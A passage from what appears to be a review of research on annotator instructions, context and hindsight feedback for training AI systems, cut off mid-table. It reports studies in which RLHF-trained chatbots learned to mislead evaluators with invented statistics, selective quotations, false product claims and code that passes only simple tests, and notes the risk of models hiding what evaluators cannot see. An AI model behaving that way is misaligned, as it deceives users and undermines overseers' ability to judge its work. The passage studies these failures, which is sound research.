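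The problem could easily arise with chatbots. A developer who needs a filter for medical answers might ask annotators whether each answer leaves out relevant information, then block every answer for which they say yes. Nearly all answers leave something out. If people judge chatbot answers as they judged meals and dogs, the filter would block many answers that the same annotators would have allowed. Asking "Should we block this answer?" would avoid that, but it would let annotators' opinions about policy influence the data.

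### Personal views and written guidelines

People who agree that hateful posts should be removed may disagree about which posts are hateful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should decide in advance whether they want this disagreement. For studying public opinion, the paper recommends a descriptive approach, which invites annotators to answer for themselves. It recommends a prescriptive approach for a company with a single content policy, which should write out the policy in enough detail to leave little room for personal views. The choice resembles Coyne's distinction between annotators who give evidence of a community's views and annotators who extend the designers' judgment.

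To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The guideline group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group did the same with only a short definition.

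In the guideline group, annotators gave the same label 93.7% of the time, and kappa was 0.78. In the personal-view group, they agreed 73.9% of the time, and kappa was only 0.20. Kappa was that low because most labels in the group were the same, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

The control group is the most informative of the three. Its members knew they were supposed to apply a standard and had a summary of it, yet their agreement was 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15. They also tended to disagree about the same posts as the people giving personal opinions. Apparently they filled the gaps in the short definition with their own views. Coyne suggested that annotators may disagree because nobody tells them whose standard to apply. This result suggests that they also need a fairly full account of the standard.

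Röttger and colleagues measured only agreement, which a poor guideline can also produce, as the 150-word rule did in the earlier example. They acknowledge that writing a guideline means choosing one belief to impose, and that this choice can disregard the views of marginalised people who had no part in it. They see the written guideline as a partial safeguard, because outsiders can read it and object.

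### Precise rules, general standards and pay

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because someone still has to decide what is excessive. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply. In *The Economics of Human Oversight*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked how the distinction affects annotators.

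They recruited 307 people online to look at 100 photographs of building entrances and say whether each entrance was barrier-free. Each participant received one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. There were six groups, because each set of instructions was tested with and without the bonus.

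| Instructions | What they required of an entrance | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | No steps, but a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable; ramps must be safe, easy to use and have a handrail | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, but a small doorstep is acceptable if technically necessary; ramps must be safe and easy to use | 76.8% | About the same as precise rules |
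| General standard | A wheelchair user can get in without another person's help | 74.9% | 2.56 |

Precise rules raised accuracy by almost 11 points. After adjusting for other differences between participants, Laux and colleagues found that the instructions had about three times the effect of a university education and six times the effect of annotation experience. People with precise rules also reported trouble with fewer images, and 56% of them said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those with the general standard.

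The bonus had a much smaller effect. Accuracy was 80.1% with it and 78.2% without it, and only the group with precise rules clearly improved, reaching 86.7%. The bonus made people slower when they had rules of either kind to check, but not when they had the general standard, which suggests that extra care helps little when people have nothing further to check.

Precise rules cost more per image because annotators took longer, but they hardly changed the cost of a correct label. For 1,000 images at an hourly wage of $5, Laux and colleagues calculate that labour costs about $3.50 under the general standard and $4.00 under precise rules. Either way, a correct label costs a little under half a cent. With precise rules and a bonus that raises the wage to $7.50, the total is $7.10, or about 0.8 cents per correct label. These figures exclude the cost of writing the rules, which the researchers did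 not measure. An organisation pays that cost only once, so it matters less as the dataset grows. Incomplete rules seem poor value, since annotators worked as slowly as with precise rules and were barely more accurate than with the general standard.

The experiment's answer key favoured the group with the precise rules, because one of the researchers had used those rules to label the photographs. An annotator with the general standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a short, gentle ramp alone without a handrail, and would be marked wrong. This probably happened often, since accuracy on entrances that the key listed as not barrier-free was 60% with the general standard and 76% with the precise rules. On the same entrances, annotators with the incomplete rules, which omitted the handrail, did no better than those with the general standard. On barrier-free entrances,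 the instructions made little difference.

Laux and colleagues reply that people with the precise rules still made mistakes, that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, and that the rules came from German building codes. This is a fair defence of the rules as a standard, but it doesn't show that the other annotators were worse at recognising which entrances a wheelchair user can get through. Of the three sets of instructions, only the general standard mentioned a wheelchair user. The annotators who received it were told most plainly whom the label was for, but they scored lowest on a test that did not directly measure whether a wheelchair user could get through.

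In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux et al. (2025) argue that developers should test the design of their instructions before relying on them. The experiment supports this advice however the scores are interpreted, because three short texts about the same doors produced noticeably different datasets.

### More words or more examples

A test would be fairer if its answer key existed before the instructions, and *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to this. Annotators outlined the medical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery, and an existing dataset supplied high-quality reference outlines. The annotators were 156 employees of four annotation companies and 708 Mechanical Turk workers. Together they annotated 14,040 images, counting repeats of the same 234 frames.

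The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions. The minimal version had 168 words on seven slides. The extended version had 446 words and added detail, counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as on-screen text covering part of an instrument. The illustrated version added pictures. To score an outline, the researchers doubled the area it shared with the reference outline and divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. They counted a score of 0 as a severe error, and in practice it meant the annotator had missed an instrument.

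The extended text made no detectable difference, but the pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by between 14% and 52% compared with the extended text. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor light or crossed instruments. The pictures helped annotators find instruments but made no clear difference to how precisely they outlined the ones they found.

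The illustrated instructions were also 961 words long, more than twice the length of the extended text, and covered more rare cases, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional cases and captions rather than the pictures. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) offers a small comparison without pictures, in which annotators looked for superficial reasoning in reviews of research papers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose only from 0.32 to 0.36 when the researchers added more guidelines, but reached 0.48 once they included worked examples. The annotators repeated the task in each round, so practice may have helped. Still, both studies suggest that annotators learn more from seeing a rule applied than from reading a longer statement of it.

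Company employees did far better than crowdworkers with all three versions. With the minimal text, the typical company made 307 severe errors and the crowdworkers made 549. The median overlap scores were 0.93 for the company employees and 0.67 for the crowdworkers. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of a severe error were about a tenth as high for an employee as for a crowdworker. The employees were not doctors, so medical knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. Each crowdworker annotated only four images, which left little chance to learn the task, while each employee annotated 72. The two groups also used different software.

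The annotation company understand.ai sponsored the annotations and had employed Rädsch, so the finding that annotation companies outperform cheaper crowdworkers calls for some caution. This matters less for the comparison between instructions, because the pictures helped the crowdworkers too. The providers worked through the versions of the instructions in a fixed order, with different annotators and at least ten days between rounds. This kept information from leaking between versions, but the study did not randomly assign annotators to them.

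The same paper includes a survey of professional annotators at five companies, with 298 usable answers. They named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor images (45%). Most wanted clients to spend more time and money on instructions. They expected both fuller text and pictures to improve their work, but the experiment supported this only for pictures. Annotators seem able to tell when instructions are poor, but they may be wrong about how to fix them. Outsiders can seldom check the instructions, since 76% of the recent medical image analysis competitions that the researchers examined did not report them.

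### Do annotators need to understand the use?

Annotators may not need to understand how their labels will be used, and the apparent benefit of understanding may come from clear instructions instead. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Röttger's control group knew what kind of judgment they were making but agreed with each other no more than people stating personal opinions did. Agreement rose only when detailed guidelines settled the doubtful cases. Laux's participants scored best with criteria that never mentioned a wheelchair user. Annotators given pictures found more surgical instruments, though the pictures added no information about what the labels were for. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, the workers marking cells all had the same clear technique to follow, and they gained little or no accuracy from learning that they were helping cancer research.

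Clearer criteria can't explain the difference in the dress-code experiment. The verdict group judged the same words and photographs as the feature group, with no better definition of a short skirt, but gave different answers. However, the verdict group had to make the decision, not just know about it, and people who knew only the setting answered much like those who didn't know it. Explaining the use to annotators may therefore do little unless the question itself asks them to take it into account.

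The experiments measured quality by agreement among annotators and by an answer key taken from the rules, and both measures also favour clear instructions. Understanding how the feedback will be used should help most in cases the rules don't cover, which these experiments were not designed to score. A fairer test would include such cases and give some annotators precise rules, some an explanation of the use, some both and some neither. The answer key would be written by people who depend on the result, who for building entrances are wheelchair users. Laux and colleagues could have given a fourth group both the precise rules and their one-sentence standard, but did not.

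### When a rule is enough

Until someone runs such a test, the law-and-economics literature that Laux and colleagues draw on is a reasonable guide. It favors rules when cases are frequent and alike, because the work of writing a rule is spread over many decisions, and standards when cases are rare and varied, because settling every detail in advance would take too much work. Annotation often involves frequent cases. Facebook, for example, has public standards against content such as the glorification of violence, but it also gave its moderators unpublished rules for handling graphic images. A leaked version of its moderators' guidelines ran to 300 pages.

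A precise rule can replace knowledge of how feedback will be used if the rule's author understands that use, has foreseen the important cases, and can describe them by features that annotators can see. For example, annotators can follow a rule that ramps need handrails without knowing the reason for it. Rädsch and colleagues similarly suggest that medical knowledge may often be necessary only for writing the instructions. But any mistake in a rule affects every annotator who follows it.

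The rule fails in cases its author did not foresee. For example, a photograph of a revolving door at street level might show no step, raised doorstep or ramp. The door would satisfy all of Laux's precise rules, but many wheelchair users could not get through it. An annotator who has only the rules should label it barrier-free. One who knows that the label is for wheelchair users can see that this is wrong. If the answer key came from the same rules, the better-informed annotator's answer would be marked wrong, and the developer would never learn that the rules had missed this case.

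Gaps of this kind are common. According to an analysis cited in *Thomson* (2026), 77% of the human-evaluation guidelines in papers from major language-technology conferences had at least one of eight kinds of flaw. These include unaddressed edge cases and unjustified assumptions about what annotators already know. Annotators may fill the gaps with their own judgment. In a study of AI-generated images, *Just a strange pic* (2025), they often flagged bias and sexual content that the prompts barely mentioned. This helps when their sense of harm matches the developer's but otherwise makes the feedback less consistent.

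Developers can close some gaps by letting annotators ask questions. For *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students labelled research abstracts in batches of 200. They could ask questions at any time and received corrected labels after each batch. Their agreement rose from 61% in the first batch to 86% in the last. There were only two annotators and no comparison group, so it is unknown how much the questions contributed. Part of what the students learned was probably the preferences of the researcher who settled their disagreements. Rädsch and colleagues answered no questions about the instructions, to treat all providers equally, so their results may understate how well written instructions work when someone is available to explain them.

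Written guidelines do not always include what annotators learn in such exchanges. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a newcomer joined two experienced annotators in the third round and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the others found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have held different views, and one person is weak evidence. But the other two had already worked through earlier rounds, and the team revised the guidelines again after further discussion.

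Revising guidelines will not remove all disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that refined its guidelines on about 50 pilot items before five people labelled each item independently. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that the guidelines were clear and that the remaining disagreement came from real boundary cases. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. To tell a vague rule from a hard case, a developer needs to know how each annotator chose a label.

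*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record the guideline they applied along with each label. If two people disagree about a post and cite different guidelines, the guidelines probably conflict. If they cite the same one, its wording may be unclear, or the case may be hard. An annotator who finds no guideline that fits the revolving door can report that, whereas the label "barrier-free" alone would have hidden the problem.

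## Experiments that show annotators the situation and the outcome

Even with excellent guidelines, annotators who see only a question may have to guess who asked it. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for a healthy adult than for someone with high blood pressure. Several research groups have therefore told annotators about the user, the earlier conversation, who wrote a post, or the result of following the advice.

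### Inventing the person who asked

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) treat the coffee question as typical in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They sampled 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models, and three language models agreed in classifying 1,881 of them as needing more context. The models then generated up to ten follow-up questions for each of these, with several possible answers to each follow-up. For coffee, a follow-up might be "Do you have hypertension?" One model, GPT-4o, then picked a consistent set of answers, one for each follow-up, to describe an imaginary user.

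The researchers compared three pairs of chatbots in three settings. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the judges had the sketch. In the second, only the judges had it. In the third, the chatbots also had it when they wrote their responses. For each pair and setting, three people judged the responses to each of 100 questions, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Other language models judged the responses to the full set of questions.

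Agreement here means the average share of judges who chose the most common verdict, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Without context, agreement among people was between 66% and 71%. The table shows how agreement changed across the three pairs, and how often each chatbot won in the pair with the most striking result.

| Who had the context | Change in agreement, people | Change in agreement, model judges | GPT-4o wins against Gemini-1.5-Flash wins, people | The same, model judges |
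|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 40% to 49% | 39% to 53% |
| Judges only | +2.7 to +5.3 points | +7.8 to +10.6 points | 41% to 51% | 54% to 46% |
| Judges and chatbots | +3.0 to +8.7 points | +2.7 to +10.9 points | 53% to 33% | 68% to 32% |

All the gains for model judges were statistically significant. Of the six gains for people, only the largest was.

People preferred Gemini when neither the chatbots nor the judges had the context, and GPT-4o when both did. The chatbots' responses also differed between those two settings. When only the judges had the context, people's preferences hardly changed, and the preferred chatbot stayed the same in the other two pairs as well. Giving model judges the context without changing the responses changed the winner in all three pairs, though one pair had been nearly tied. The human reversal therefore mostly reflects GPT-4o's greater skill at using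 information about a user, which could not have been seen in a test without such information.

The human evaluation was also small. After the researchers dropped questions without a majority verdict, Gemini led by 40 wins to 33 in the first setting, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o led by 48 to 30 in the third.

### Better judgments or more uniform ones

The judges who received the context also had a different task. People without it only chose the better response, while people with it first went through the follow-up answers and marked whether each response had respected them. Model judges with the context were explicitly told to choose the response that incorporated more of the answers. Both procedures encourage counting, and judges who count the same things will tend to agree even if they don't understand the user any better.

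Suppose the earlier question about a baby's fever comes with four facts: the baby is six weeks old, and the parent wants a short answer, in numbered steps, in plain language. Response A is short, plain and numbered but ignores the baby's age. Response B is a long, technical paragraph that tells the parent to seek emergency care. A fits three of the four facts and B only one. Judges who count how many facts each response fits will all choose A, and they will be wrong for the same reason as the annotators who followed the 150-word rule.

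The people in the experiment could overrule their checklists, so they may have weighed the answers more sensibly than this. When given context, both they and the model judges cited style less often and content more often to justify their choices, a shift of 5 to 7 percentage points. This is desirable, but people who have just completed a checklist about content are likely to mention content. Giving some judges the description of the user without the checklist would show how much the description alone contributes.

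The imaginary users may also differ from real ones. Malaviya and colleagues had 251 people check the follow-ups for 154 of the questions. Majorities considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic. A set counted as realistic if someone could plausibly give any of its answers, so the check did not establish whether the answers were equally common, or whether the person who typed the question would have given the one GPT-4o picked. If most people who ask how antibiotics work are beginners but half the imaginary ones are doctors, the test will favour chatbots that are good at talking to doctors.

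Leaving the user out also introduces a bias. The researchers asked a model to rate how well GPT-4o's answers, written without any context, would suit different readers. The answers seemed to suit Western readers, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults best. Human ratings correlated moderately with the model's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the result for income is doubtful. Annotators given no description of the user presumably imagine one too, and each may imagine someone different. Describing an invented user at least puts the assumption in writing, so a developer who knows the real users can correct it.

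### How much of the conversation to show

When a user has already been talking to a system, the conversation provides context that would otherwise have to be invented, but reading it takes time. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how much of this context annotators need. They took one response from each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Seventy-eight Mechanical Turk workers took part, and three judged each response in each version of the task. The workers judged whether a recommended film was relevant to the user's request and, in a separate task, how useful the response was to the user. In the usefulness task, they could also see the user's next message.

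Some annotators saw none of the earlier conversation, some saw part of it, and some saw all of it. Others received a short substitute instead.

| What annotators saw besides the current exchange | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
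| The user's own first statement of what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A statement of the user's need written by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| A summary written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as annotators saw more of the conversation, but of the three amounts shown, the full conversation produced the lowest agreement on usefulness. Siro and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on usefulness to conflicting evidence. For example, a system might recommend a film that had already come up, and the user might reply that they will watch it. An annotator who sees only the reply will call the recommendation useful, but one who has read the whole conversation has to weigh the user's enthusiasm against the repetition, and reasonable people may weigh them differently. The drop in agreement could therefore mean that annotators understood the case better.

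Annotators who saw less also gave more favourable ratings. The researchers suggest that, without the earlier messages, people had no grounds for marking a response down. Hiring more annotators would not correct this shared bias. For relevance, labels from annotators who saw none of the conversation matched labels from those who saw all of it only 61% of the time. For usefulness, they matched about 15% of the time, although annotators within each group agreed moderately well. A developer who looked only at kappa, which measures agreement within a group, would not have known that showing the conversation would change most of the usefulness labels.

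The user's first statement of what they wanted produced the highest agreement on both measures, with far less reading. This probably depends on the material, since users in this collection usually kept to one request throughout. A patient who mentions a new symptom in the eighth message would be a different case. The researchers also caution that the label on which these annotators agreed may not always have been the most accurate. They had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films, so they could not say which amount of context gave the right answer. (Raters of machine translation face a similar choice between one sentence and the whole document.)

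### Who wrote the post

Annotators can also be given context about the author. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that a classifier trained on a widely used collection of labelled tweets flagged 46% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in a dialect associated with white speakers. The original annotators had seen only the text. Words that are insulting from a stranger can be ordinary among speakers of the dialect, so the researchers tested whether knowing more about the author would change the labels.

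Separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers labelled the same 1,351 tweets. A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw a program's estimate of the tweet's dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. The share of tweets in African American English that workers said could offend someone was 42.5% in the control group, 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. The share that workers said offended them personally was 26.9% in the control group, 23.2% in the dialect group and 18.0% in the race group, and for this question only the race group's difference from the control group was statistically significant.

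So information about the author changed people's judgments of identical items, which Malaviya and colleagues could not show as clearly. But besides giving the author's dialect or race, the informed workers' instructions explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and listed examples that count as harmless in African American English. Part of the effect may come from this rule. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues suggest that some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

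The researchers had good linguistic reasons to think the control group was too severe, since earlier research had found that speakers of the dialect understand many of these phrases as harmless. But the experiment had no correct labels to compare against, and a lower average doesn't show that workers judged the right tweets harmless. Someone told to be lenient toward a dialect may also accept a real insult written in it, perhaps one aimed at another speaker. Labels from people who use the dialect would help distinguish such insults from harmless phrases. They would also help with the program's mistakes, because many African Americans do not write in this dialect and some people who write in it are not African American.

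### Judging advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) that ordinary feedback comes too early, because people often learn how good advice was only after following it. An evaluator who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot's own claims influence that prediction. If the chatbot falsely says that a television can play 3D films, a customer who believes it will give a high rating, and training will reward the false claim.

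The difference can be written as two estimates of how much an answer is worth:

Foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

Hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate world model predicts without having read the conversation

A world model simulates what happens next. A false promise raises the foresight value directly. It can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the customer does, and a customer who buys the wrong television is worse off. The world model may make mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by convincing the customer of them.

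The main experiment used a simulated shop and went through these steps:

1. The researchers created three products with different prices and eight features each. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer could not.
2. A simulated customer with one firm requirement, such as 3D playback, consulted the chatbots of two shops.
3. After each conversation, the customer bought a product or left.
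4. The world model revealed whether the purchase met the requirement.
5. The customer chose the shop with the better service.
6. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 comparisons of this kind.

The ordinary version of RLHF left out step 4. In both versions, a large language model played the customer and the evaluator, so no human feedback went into the training.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its true benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer needed a television that played 3D films and the two suitable models cost $1,475 and $1,807, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored about 0.82.

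With immediate feedback, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to customers was −0.71. Its advice usually led them to buy the wrong thing. With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning how their purchase had turned out. Participants who bought nothing got no new information before the second rating.

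| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the outcome, people could not tell the two chatbots apart. Afterwards, the same people rated the first one more than a full point lower. This matters for training because their first ratings gave almost no sign that they would dislike a product without the feature they needed. The purchases were imaginary, so real buyers might have questioned the chatbot more closely before spending their own money.

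A theorem in the same paper gives a sense of how far ahead evaluators would need to see. Suppose later consequences count for less, with each step multiplied by a factor γ below 1, and evaluators choose between outcomes by a logistic formula like the one that reward models use. After N steps, the error in the difference between two outcomes is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

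If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps, which is too loose to be useful, and about 0.05 after 50 steps. The proof assumes the consequences are given, so its guarantee does not cover simulated ones.

### What a simulated outcome leaves out

One of the paper's examples shows how a partial outcome can mislead evaluators. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on feedback given after outcomes mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. Evaluators learned only about the product the customer had bought, so the outcome would not have shown them the cheaper one. Theorists have a related worry that evaluators who see only part of what an AI does may reward it for hiding the rest. The researchers also trained chatbots on feedback from evaluators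 who saw all the facts about every product, which solves this particular problem but is rarely possible outside a simulation.

The shop is also unusually easy to simulate, because facts such as whether a television plays 3D films are listed in a table. In one test, replacing the large world model with the small chatbot's own model lowered the benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12, but this is weak evidence about subjects where consequences are hard to predict. If a world model simulating the result of the fever answer did not account for the danger of a high temperature in a six-week-old baby, it might show the baby recovering at home, and the annotator would approve the bad answer with more confidence than before. Sound medical advice is also sometimes followed by a bad result by chance, so evaluators who see a single outcome may rate good advice poorly.

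Liang and colleagues checked the simulated evaluator by comparing its choices with those of people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. It matched the majority every time. But with only ten scenarios, an evaluator that agreed with the majority just three quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

### When annotators have the facts but not the time

Annotators who are given the relevant information may still be unable to use it. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. The readers could consult the passage, which was several thousand words long, but they had only three minutes. In a separate task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could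 run it on tests of their own.

The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF without telling the evaluators which was which. They tried two reward models for the questions and a simple automatic test for the programs. Training hardly improved correctness, but evaluators approved far more of the wrong outputs afterwards. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

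Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs from after RLHF. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance with invented statistics or selective quotations, and at writing programs that passed the few simple tests people tried but failed others. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment doesn't establish how much a longer limit would help.

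In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned what caused the increase. They examined the code and found that the reward models had never received the passages. The model in training had received only the opening part, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly. Without the passages, the reward models could do little more than reward arguments that sounded good. One of the original researchers replied that the information was limited by design, because human evaluators often have limited information, but the published paper had not mentioned this.

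Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reward models, with full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy remained close to guessing. This is good evidence that context matters somewhere in the process. However, they restored the passages to the model in training and to the reward model at the same time, so the better-informed reward model may not be the only cause of the improvement.

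They did not repeat the human study. The original evaluators accepted those wrong answers with the passages in front of them, and that finding still holds. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have produced such misleading answers. It applies less to the programming task, where the researchers had cut only about a third of the problem descriptions.

### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

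Real outcomes would avoid the problems of invented ones, and researchers have begun to collect them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after a related event. For example, if someone asks for travel advice and later receives a booking confirmation by email, the extension asks whether the advice influenced the decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

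Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating. Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downward, and participants said they had checked the advice against other sources or looked at their options again. The direction fits the results from the simulated shop, but the statistical evidence is weak. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and trust was one of six qualities that participants rated. If nothing had changed and the six ratings were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Asking people whether they would rate something differently may also encourage them to do so. And a booking email does not prove that they followed the advice, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge.

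Users' follow-up messages are another source of hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses them and needs no annotators. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The method adds the complaint to the model's input and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer should have been. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, and training steers the model away from them.

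These are real users who know their own situation, so annotators don't have to imagine it. But they can complain only about faults they notice before they leave. A parent who gets the friendly fever answer may thank the chatbot and leave, so the thank-you would be the only message to learn from.

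## What learning algorithms assume about annotators, and tests of teaching them

A parent's thank-you may mean that the advice worked or only that it was polite. The designer of an algorithm that learns from such messages has to decide in advance which meaning to assume. Comparisons raise the same problem, most visibly when annotators compare short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot. An annotator who picks the first clip may mean that more good things happened in it, or that the robot made better decisions. If the designer assumes the wrong meaning, the algorithm will learn the wrong thing even from a careful and honest judgment.

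Annotators are rarely told how the algorithm will interpret their choices. Researchers have tried telling them in a few experiments, almost entirely in simple games. Theoretical results on annotators and algorithms that work from different information suggest that explaining more can sometimes make the feedback worse.

### Two meanings of a better path

Researchers call the stretch of behaviour that an annotator sees a segment. The partial return of a segment is the total reward collected within it. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour:

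Regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected in the segment + best total still possible from its end)

Suppose a vehicle is five moves from a goal worth 50 points. Each move subtracts 1 point and each coin adds 1. With no coins on the direct route, the best possible total is 45. An annotator compares two paths of two moves each. On path A, the vehicle moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while on path B it moves toward the goal and collects none.

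| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −2 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 7 | 3 |
| Best total still possible from the end | 43 | 47 |
| Best final total | 43 | 45 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

Reward models turn a difference like this into a probability with the logistic function. If annotators judge by partial return, the chance that they prefer A is logistic(0 − (−2)), or 0.88. If they judge by regret, it is logistic(0 − 2), or 0.12.

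Now suppose most annotators choose B because it heads for the goal, but the algorithm assumes partial return. It has to find rewards that make B's two moves worth more than A's. Both segments stop short of the goal, so the 50 points can't explain the choice. The algorithm might give coins a negative reward, or give the squares near the goal a reward of their own.

Most RLHF research assumes that people judge by partial return, but they seem to judge more by regret. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), regret predicted people's choices better, and rewards learned by assuming regret were closer to the ones people had in mind. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates why with two segments that both have a partial return of −2. Similarly, if path A had no coins, A and B would have equal partial returns, so the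 usual model would predict that annotators split evenly, although A wastes two moves and B wastes none.

The wrong assumption doesn't always do damage. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it can learn how much worse each move is than the best one available. A vehicle that always picks the best-scoring move would still drive well, even though the scores are not the rewards the designer wanted.

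Showing annotators whole journeys also avoids the problem. If both vehicles continue to the goal by the shortest route, A finishes with 43 points and B with 45, a difference of 2 in B's favour on either measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences over complete sequences of behaviour partly for this reason. However, a single choice between two long journeys gives little information about which moves made the difference.

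### Showing, training and rewording

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how annotators choose, instead of changing the algorithm or the clips. Participants first learned a delivery game with rules like those in the example, plus sheep that took away 50 points and ended the trip. They then compared pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. Everyone learned the point values, so the researchers knew what participants ought to care about, but the learning algorithm received only the participants' choices.

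In the first experiment, on Mechanical Turk, one group saw the partial return of each segment, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. All three answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers.

The second experiment taught people to use one of the two measures. Participants calculated it for several segments, studied a worked example, and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. The researchers also told them what to ignore. The partial-return group, for example, was taught to disregard whether the vehicle looked likely to score more later. In a follow-up, participants had the same training but judged segments from a new game, in which a spaceship crossed asteroid fields under a different scoring system.

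The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

To test whether any of this improved learning, the researchers divided the choices into batches, learned a set of rewards from each batch, and had a vehicle act on those rewards. They counted how often the vehicle's score was near-optimal, meaning it closed more than 90% of the gap between the scores of random driving and the best possible driving.

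| What the researchers changed | Intended meaning | Participants (changed group / control) | Choices that fit that meaning (control → changed group) | Learned rewards compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
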